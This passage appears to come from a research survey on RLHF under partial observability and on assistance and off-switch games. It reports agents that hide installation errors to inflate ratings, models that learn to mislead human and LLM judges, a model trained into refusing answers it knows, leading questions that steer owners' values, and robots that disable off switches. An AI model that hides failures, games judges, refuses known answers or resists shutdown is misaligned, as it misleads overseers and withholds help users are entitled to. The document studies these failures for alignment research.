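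For example, let a successful installation be worth 1 and a failed one 0. An open policy prints a message whether the installation succeeds or fails, and it succeeds 70 percent of the time. A hiding policy suppresses every message, so its log is always clean, and it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The rater believes there is a 0.9 probability that an installation with a clean log succeeded.

| Policy | True value J | How good it looks, J_obs |
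|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If β is 5, the rater prefers a clean log to an error message 98.9 percent of the time, and to a success message 37.8 percent of the time. A standard algorithm uses these frequencies to calculate returns of 0 for an error message, 0.9 for a clean log and 1 for a success message. It assumes that she saw the runs themselves, so it gives every run with a clean log a return of 0.9, including the runs that failed. Training therefore favours the hiding policy.

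By Proposition 4.1 of the paper, if a given run always produces the same observation and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the policies that are optimal under RLHF are those that maximise J_obs. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that has no separate reward model.

The rater makes a wrong assumption about clean logs. If she knew exactly which policy she was rating and reasoned perfectly, she would give the hiding policy's logs 0.5. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would then always equal J. But training keeps changing the policy, and she may have learned what a clean log means from an earlier version that didn't hide anything.

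### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a run in either direction. Lang and colleagues define its overestimation error E⁺ as the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error E⁻ as the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The hiding policy's failures look 0.9 better than they are, and its successes look 0.1 worse. Half of its runs fail and half succeed, so the average overestimate across all runs is 0.45 and the average underestimate is 0.05.

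They then compare a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is also higher.
- It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its true value J is also lower.

The hiding policy shows deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater's beliefs, whether or not the AI planned it. (The next section covers AIs that reason strategically about what the human sees.) Overjustification is less obviously bad, since the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour going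 through the old work in detail. The advisor learns more about the work, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

By Theorem 4.5, RLHF can go wrong in only these two ways when the observations are of the same kind. If a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy π* doesn't maximise J_obs, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

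The proof is short. For any run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so for any policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The policy π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, so the difference J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. This difference equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so π_obs must have higher average overestimation than π* or lower average underestimation. If its overestimation is higher, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If its underestimation is lower, it shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

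The theorem doesn't imply that a policy chosen by RLHF must look better than it is. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which a suboptimal policy is better than it looks, and others in which an optimal policy looks better than it is.

### Two installations

In their first example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also send error messages to /dev/null, which discards them. Hiding a failure subtracts another 1, because the rater dislikes it. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, she can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

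| What the agent does | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater scores an open failure at −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but she scores its log at −2, halfway between the values of a hidden failure and a harmless stop. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. An open failure would score higher only if, on seeing that log, she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

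A suspicious rater causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, and the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability 0.9. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but she estimates its value at −4.4. She correctly values an open attempt to install CUDA at −2.5. The trained agent therefore makes the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the rater would otherwise suspect a hidden failure.

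In the second example, the agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer logs only errors, so a successful install doesn't appear in the log. The agent can also ask for a long log that reports everything, which the rater finds annoying. Relative to having only Python installed, a success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, and the annoyance subtracts 1. Again, half the attempts succeed. The result depends on the rater's trust, which is the probability she gives to a success with default logging when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

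| What the agent does | J | J_obs with trust 0.1 | J_obs with trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs it quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs it with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the rater's trust is below 0.3, training favours the long log, and above 0.3 it favours skipping NumPy. It never favours the quiet installation, which is the best policy. Skipping always looks better to the rater because it produces the same log as a successful quiet installation without the risk of a visible failure. A developer who saw too many long logs and told raters to be more trusting would end up with an agent that doesn't install NumPy.

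Lang and colleagues trained small agents on the choices of simulated raters. In the CUDA example the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example they did so with four exceptions.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

The problem arises partly because the algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything. If it were given her beliefs, it could treat her choices as evidence about the runs she had in mind. In the example of the hiding policy, it could attribute her 0.9 rating of a clean log to her belief that the run probably succeeded, and it would have no basis for crediting the failed runs.

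Even then the feedback may leave something open. Let x be the value of a success with a clean log, and y the value of a failure with a clean log. Her rating gives the algorithm a single equation:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9

The true values, x = 1 and y = 0, satisfy it, but x = 0 and y = 9 also satisfy it and would make failing in secret the best thing an agent could do. The rater would make the same choices in either case, so no number of further comparisons would show which values are correct.

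Theorem 5.2 describes everything the feedback can't distinguish. A return function fits the rater's choices just as well as the true G if it equals G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions:

1. Its average is zero under every belief that an observation could give her.
2. It is the total of some assignment of rewards to states.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. The plant robot's two designers, who disagreed about healthy and rotting roots, had utility functions whose difference averaged to zero after every history under the robot's beliefs. Each G′ also averages to zero, but under the rater's beliefs.

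The ambiguity disappears if the only G′ that meets both conditions is zero. This happens in the NumPy example, where one kind of change to the returns would leave all the ratings the same, but no assignment of rewards to states produces it. It also happens in the simpler example if the designers tell the algorithm that a success is worth 1 whatever the log looks like, because y must then be 0. Any ambiguity that remains is harmless if the same policy is optimal under every return function that fits the feedback.

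This ambiguity can cause harm in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns an enormous value to success with error messages turned off fits every choice the rater makes, and an agent trained on it would hide its errors. In one case, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs does (Lang et al.).

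The paper tests the repair in four situations: the CUDA example with a trusting rater and with a suspicious one, and the NumPy example with high and low trust. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three, though the paper attributes its success with the suspicious CUDA rater to luck, since the feedback there was still ambiguous. In the fourth, with the trusting CUDA rater, the agent kept hiding its errors.

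All this assumes that the algorithm models the rater's beliefs correctly. Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. But the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose the algorithm has the correct value of 1 for a success, but its belief model uses 0.8 for the rater's probability that a clean log means success, when her actual probability is 0.9. It solves 0.8 + 0.2y = 0.9, where y is the value of a hidden failure, and gets y = 0.5. The hiding policy then has an estimated value of 0.75, which is still higher than the open policy's. The algorithm needed to estimate the rater's probability at above 0.83 to make the right choice.

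### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the program works, because nobody who looks at a log really assigns probabilities to complete sequences of machine states. Each feature has a value to the rater, and her rating is the sum of those values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. This also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, like someone who reads every line of a proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

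The main example comes from an early experiment at OpenAI, in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. An algorithm given the raters' beliefs could have inferred that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and rewarded grasping.

The ambiguity can disappear more easily if there are fewer features than possible runs. Suppose the rater cares about whether the installation worked and whether the agent hid an error. When she sees a success message, she is sure that the installation worked and no error was hidden. When she sees an error message, she is sure that the installation failed and no error was hidden. When she sees a clean log, she assigns probability 0.9 to a working installation and 0.1 to a hidden error. If she rates the success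 message 1, the error message 0 and the clean log 0.8, a working installation must be worth 1 and a hidden error −1, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The algorithm has learned how much she dislikes hidden errors, although she never knowingly saw one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough between observations to cover every combination of features that can occur.

Developers don't know the features a rater uses to judge the AI's behavior, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can replace hers. They say that one belief model covers another if it can represent every return function, together with the resulting feedback, that the other can. A model can replace the rater's true one if it covers it and leaves no ambiguity about the return function. A sufficient condition for covering is that some linear translation turns the model's features into hers and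 agrees with her beliefs about each observation. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models, because researchers can already use linear methods to translate some of these models' internal representations into human concepts. They report no experiments. Their proposal also relies on the AI containing the rater's concepts, which is again the problem of latent variables in human models.

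### Raters who run out of time

The best-known experiment with human raters is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Then 35 people judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run tests.

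These people didn't supply the training signal. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work that people accepted, before and after |
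|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed on either task. After training, the models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed all the tests the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

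Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work but came to doubt it, for reasons they give in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from the excerpt. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the only thing left to learn was persuasion. The three researchers repeated the training with a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full stories, and made some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

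The ICLR Blogposts analysis repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The original paper's first author said that the judges in an earlier study hadn't been given the whole story either. The analysis argues in response that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction.

A reward model that can't see the story is an extreme case of a rater with partial observations, so the theory still predicts the original result. But that result is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both networks the text. Its link to partial observability is also weaker than it seems, because when Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened stories and the blind reward model, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

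*RLHS* (2025) studies feedback that comes too early. It compares ordinary RLHF, in which people rate advice when they receive it, with training on ratings given after a simulation of the advice's consequences. Ordinary RLHF produced higher satisfaction at the time, but training on the later ratings did better on the user's true utility and on ratings made in hindsight.

### Judges without an answer key

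Many developers now use a language model as the rater. It reads the whole answer, but without an answer key it can be just as wrong as a human rater about whether the answer is correct. Experiments with language model raters are easy to repeat and to check against the correct answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with other models as judges. After the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had trained for 150 steps with a judge of 3 billion parameters, the judge accepted 90 percent of its test answers, up from 69 percent, but the model's accuracy had slipped from 61 to 59 percent. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, accuracy on a larger test rose by 5.4 points, so the training method could have improved the model. The worst result came from the smaller model and a judge with 1 billion parameters.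 By the end, the judge accepted nearly every answer, but only 2 percent were correct.

The more accurately a judge could separate right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the models fooled it by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of model and judge). With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 61 percent while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 66 to 78 percent. In one wrong answer that this judge accepted, the steps were good until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

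In Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy went from 21 to 20 percent. Zhou breaks the gap between the two down as

pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

This is the identity behind Theorem 4.5, for answers worth either 1 or 0. It also means the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model was allowed to reason, it got more than three quarters of the problems right, and the gap was only about 0.1.

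Even a panel of three models from different companies, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training. When the judge had to work out its own answer before using the one it was judging, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72 percent to about 1 percent, and training with this judge as the reward didn't raise it again. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so the method offers little protection on problems the judge can't solve.

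*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges trained to reason are better raters for tasks with no checkable answer. Models trained with ordinary judges got near-perfect scores from those judges but low scores from a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b is also a language model, so a high score from it still measures how good the work looks.

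### Correct answers that the judge rejects

Most of these experiments are about overestimation, but in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) report a case of underestimation. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

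Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated at least 98 percent likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96 percent likely. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that the model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers.

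After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked for 98 percent of the 187 other such capitals it had known, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. It still knew most of the answers it withheld, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94 percent of the refused capitals right. On the full set of test questions, its true score fell from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100, while a model trained with the answer key reached 83.7.

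Under Lang and colleagues' definitions, this is overjustification, as is skipping NumPy when the rater is trusting. The model avoids being underestimated but does less good as a result. "Overjustification" is a poor name for this because the model gives the rater no extra information.

To check that the twelve answers were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts at a milder setting and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. The model refused 5 percent of questions about other capitals when all twelve were accepted, and 90 percent when all twelve were rejected. The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer, spread much less, and the model mostly memorised the answer for that one question. Wang's and Zhou's models, however, got better at passing off wrong answers as right on new questions, perhaps because they had learned a way of writing. Yue and Vance also found that a judge's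 preferences about the form of an answer, such as its length, carried over to new questions.

A developer who tracked only accuracy and the overall refusal rate would have missed the loss, because both were about the same as after training with an equally strict judge that rejected answers at random. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges doubted the same answers. It worked better to drop the judge and reward the model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. The model then refused 11 percent of the capitals and scored 82.9.

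## Assistants and humans who each see different things

The reward model used in RLHF is a single guess at what people want, and the AI learns to act on that guess no matter how doubtful it is. A designer could instead treat the utility function as a hidden fact about the world, like the position of the tiger, and have the agent infer it from what people say and do. Dewey (2011) called these agents value learners in *Learning What to Value*.

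### Averaging over utility functions

A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each of them a probability for any history. It values an action a at

EU(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where h runs over the histories that might follow. The LessWrong article *value learning* compares this agent to AIXI, except that it also averages over utility functions.

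Suppose the plant robot now has a garden bed, and an owner who is equally likely to want flowers or tomatoes. Flowers are worth 10 if she wants flowers, tomatoes are worth 4 if she wants tomatoes, and the wrong crop is worth 0. If the robot plants without asking, its best choice is flowers, which are worth 5 on average. If it asks her first and she answers truthfully, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. So it asks, for the same reason the agent in the tiger problem listens.

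The difficult part is specifying P(U | h). Dewey's agents can learn any utility function if their designers tell them what counts as evidence, but a careless rule of evidence can give an agent a reason to pick its own values. Suppose the rule is that the owner wants whatever she says she wants. The robot could ask, "You'd like flowers, wouldn't you?" Everyone who wants flowers would say yes, and so would 80 percent of those who want tomatoes. The robot therefore expects a yes with probability 0.9 and values the leading question at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. It asks that question instead of the plain one, although the owner's true average is then only 5.4. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when value-learning agents have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

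A better rule accounts for how the question affects the answer. The robot then calculates that a yes to the leading question raises the probability of flowers only from 0.5 to 0.56, so it values that question at 5.4 and asks the plain one. Like the agent in the tiger problem, a robot with this rule can't expect to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. But the rule requires an accurate model of how people's answers depend on what they want.

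That model also has to cover things people have never had a chance to choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an AI should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. For example, someone who works hard to keep her grandchildren healthy probably cares about the air they will breathe in fifty years, even if she has never done anything about it. The model must also separate ends from means. An owner who buys fertiliser every month wants healthy plants, and a robot that inferred she valued the fertiliser itself might stockpile it.

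### Assistance games

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines the general version of an assistance game as a POMDP with two players, a human and an AI assistant. Each player has its own actions and observations, and both players' actions affect the next state. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Both players maximise the same total reward, but only the human knows θ. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and learns about it from the human's actions.

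The solution is an optimal policy pair, which consists of one policy for each player and has the highest expected total reward of any pair. Designers don't have to program the assistant to ask questions or tell the human to teach it, because the optimal pair includes both whenever they raise the expected reward. RLHF is a narrow case of this framework in which the human's only move is to pick the better of two runs.

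### The off-switch game

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch anything once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a one-step assistance game to study when a robot would leave the switch alone. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's utility to the human, U. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can defer, telling the human what it plans to do and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. She knows U and allows the action only if U isn't negative.

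Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If U = 10 | If U = −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring gives the better of the other two results in each case. In general, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U and never less than 0. It is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision gives it information about U.

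A switch that worked at random would be no use to the robot. If lightning turned the robot off 40 percent of the time, leaving the switch connected would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would disconnect it and get 2. A robot that replaced its uncertainty about the action's value with the average would also see no benefit in asking. It would treat the action as worth exactly 2, so it would see any chance of the human stopping it as a chance of a mistake.

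### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes press the switch at the wrong time. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. The robot is right 60 percent of the time when it acts, so it defers only if the human is more likely to be right than it is. A robot that was 99 percent sure of its action would defer only to someone who was right more than 99 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise traces deference to the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's.

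Sometimes the robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show its passenger a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for robots whose belief about U is a normal distribution. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action with utility U, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

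Var(U) · E[π′(U)] − |E[U]| · P(correction)

where a correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections had nothing to do with U. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence, although the formula seems to imply that robots should be as uncertain as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. Forcing a robot to be less certain than its evidence warrants makes it ineffective, and it loses more value when it has many actions to choose from.

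*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies robots that estimate a person's utilities with machine learning. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about its estimates. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems on models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

### When the assistant also knows something

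In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each player a private observation. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code alone is worth 0, and running it is worth:

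| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human must decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Averaged over both versions, the result is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and defers to the human only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. The best plan therefore includes an action that the human has no chance to stop, even though the assistant shares her goals and she reasons perfectly. On version 2.0, where running legacy code is worth −1, she would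 have stopped it if she had known that the code was legacy.

### How information changes deference

Deference is simple when one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if neither sees the full state. If the human is the better informed, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant always defers. If the assistant is the better informed, there is one in which it never does. It is tempting to conclude that telling the human more would always make the assistant defer more, but Garber and colleagues found a counterexample. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

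| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always defer to her. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and defer only on type B, which raises the average to 4/3.

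The extra digit makes her a worse judge of type A code. She now agrees on version 1.1 because type B code works well there, even though type A code doesn't. Deferring on type A code is therefore worth 1/3, down from 1 when she saw only the first digit, and less than the 2/3 from running it at once.

An assistant with less information can also defer less. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer and can tell whether there are few, some or many. It acts without asking only if there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts without asking in both cases.

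Garber and colleagues adapt a theorem from economics to show that giving either player more information never lowers the best average payoff the pair can achieve. This holds only if the human considers why the assistant is deferring to her. If she ignores that reason, giving her more information can lower the payoff. For example, a new detail might lead her to refuse an action that is bad on average but good in the cases where the assistant defers.

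### When the assistant can say only a little

Unrestricted communication would solve the file-deletion problem. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, it could always defer to her, and the average would be 2 because the code would run only where it works. Alternatively, she could tell the assistant her version and let it decide.

A limited channel can have the opposite effect on deference. Suppose the assistant's code is type X or Y with probability 1/4 each and type Z with probability 1/2. The human has one of four equally likely systems, and running the code is worth:

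| Human's system | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

This example is from Garber and colleagues, with numbers filled in and the payoff for Z on system 3 changed from 2 to 3. With a payoff of 2, two of the plans tie and the example doesn't quite prove their point.

| Messages the assistant can choose from | Best plan | Average |
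|---|---|---|
| One, so it says nothing useful | Always defer | 7.5 |
| Two | Defer on X and Y, run Z without asking | 9.875 |
| Three | Always defer | 10.375 |

With two messages, the assistant needs to tell the human whether the code is X or Y, because confusing them greatly lowers the payoff. It has no message left for Z, which is fairly safe to run anyway. If it always deferred, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the average payoff would be 9.75. Adding the second message therefore makes the assistant defer in half of cases instead of all of them. If X and Y are rarer, the assistant defers even less often, and the paper shows that the share of cases can be arbitrarily close to zero. In other games, giving the human fewer messages makes the assistant defer less.

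### Hiding things to help

An assistant can also use its private knowledge to control what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a human who asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA are available. The assistant sees which of the available versions are compatible with her other software. It can't tell her, but it can hide versions from the list. She then installs one of the versions she sees, which is worth 1 if it is compatible and 0 if it isn't.

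Suppose a human must choose among four versions, only one of which is compatible. With the full list, she has to guess and succeeds 25 percent of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know that anything is missing from the list.

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the second could be produced from the first without knowing the state. Hiding a version meets this definition. But if the human knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of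 policies in which the assistant's policy, judged as a whole in this way, doesn't interfere.

An assistant with no private information never needs interfering actions. In one example, it installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, so the average payoff is 0. In the optimal policy pair, the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only if CUDA works, and the average payoff is 0.5. This assistant gains by revealing errors that RLHF can teach an agent to hide.

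The second reason the paper gives for interference is to learn what the human wants. In one example, she is choosing between two computers on a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant can make one look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use what it learns to schedule her later jobs. This would be unnecessary if she used her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines. But people are unlikely to do this unless they have agreed on the code in advance.

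The third reason is to prevent mistakes. A human must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Suppose she picks the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in expected value given what she has read. With the summary, d is always 4 and she gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, d is 1 or 7 and she gets 3.86, because she makes more mistakes when the difference is small. The assistant therefore gives her the summary, even though it has no private information.

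| Reason to interfere | What removes it |
|---|---|
| To pass on what only the assistant knows | The assistant has no private information, or can tell the human everything at no cost |
| To find out what the human prefers | She is willing to signal her preferences through her choices, or both players can communicate freely |
| To prevent the human's mistakes | She chooses optimally and the assistant has no private information |

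Free communication is an optimistic assumption, since reading messages takes time and people don't always understand them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text. They also simulated a human choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. If the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average result. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant's private information increased. When the human's choices were almost random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products.

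No people took part in these simulations. A user would have trouble telling this kind of help from manipulation, because an assistant that hides options to serve its own ends can show her the same shortened list. The paper suggests that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them.

### What the results take for granted

All of these results assume that the assistant and the human share a utility function, so they don't apply if training produces an assistant with a different one. Garber and colleagues also point out that even a shared payoff function, if it is the one closest to what the human acts to maximise, may not express all her preferences. An assistant that avoids shutdown to raise that payoff may therefore still be doing something she would object to.

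The players must also find the optimal policies, which is NEXP-hard for general assistance games with private observations, and so probably harder than any problem in PSPACE. If the players share all their information, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP, which is another reason to let them communicate. Real assistants will use approximations, which could make them interfere or avoid shutdown either more or less than the theory predicts.

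Common knowledge of the game also matters. In the example with codes X, Y and Z, suppose the human misreads the message for X as the one for Y, and vice versa. She then agrees to run X on system 2 and Y on system 1, each of which loses 40. The average falls from 9.875 to 2.375, less than a third of what the players could get without messages.

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the off-switch results also hold only if asking the human doesn't reduce utility. In the original example, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot will defer as long as asking reduces utility by less than 4. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, deferring to a perfect judge is worth only 0.1 more, so a small reduction is enough to stop it from deferring.

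### If the prior is wrong

The case for deference depends most on the robot's prior over what people want. Suppose a type of action is good 60 percent of the time, but the robot's prior says 99 percent. A good action is worth 10, a bad one -10, and a blocked one 0, and the human judges actions correctly 95 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5.5. If the prior gives no probability to the action being bad, no evidence can correct the prior, and the robot will interpret every attempt to stop it as a mistake.

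Learning from other sources can make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. With another source, the robot might prefer to disable its switch and then find out whether the action is good. Suppose its prior is the correct 60 percent, and it expects to learn U exactly by reading the human's old messages. Disabling the switch and then reading the messages is worth 6, while deferring to a human who is right 95 percent of the time is worth 5.5. If the robot then misinterprets the messages, nobody can switch it off. Critics call a version of this argument the problem of fully updated deference, because the robot stops deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn.

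Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent with a fixed utility function has the worst possible prior, since it gives every alternative a probability of zero, so even an imperfect broad prior is an improvement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should accurately represent the uncertainty in the robot's evaluations, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* examines whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Designers would need a prior that includes what people want and a reasonably accurate model of how people show it, but they wouldn't have to know exactly what those wants are.

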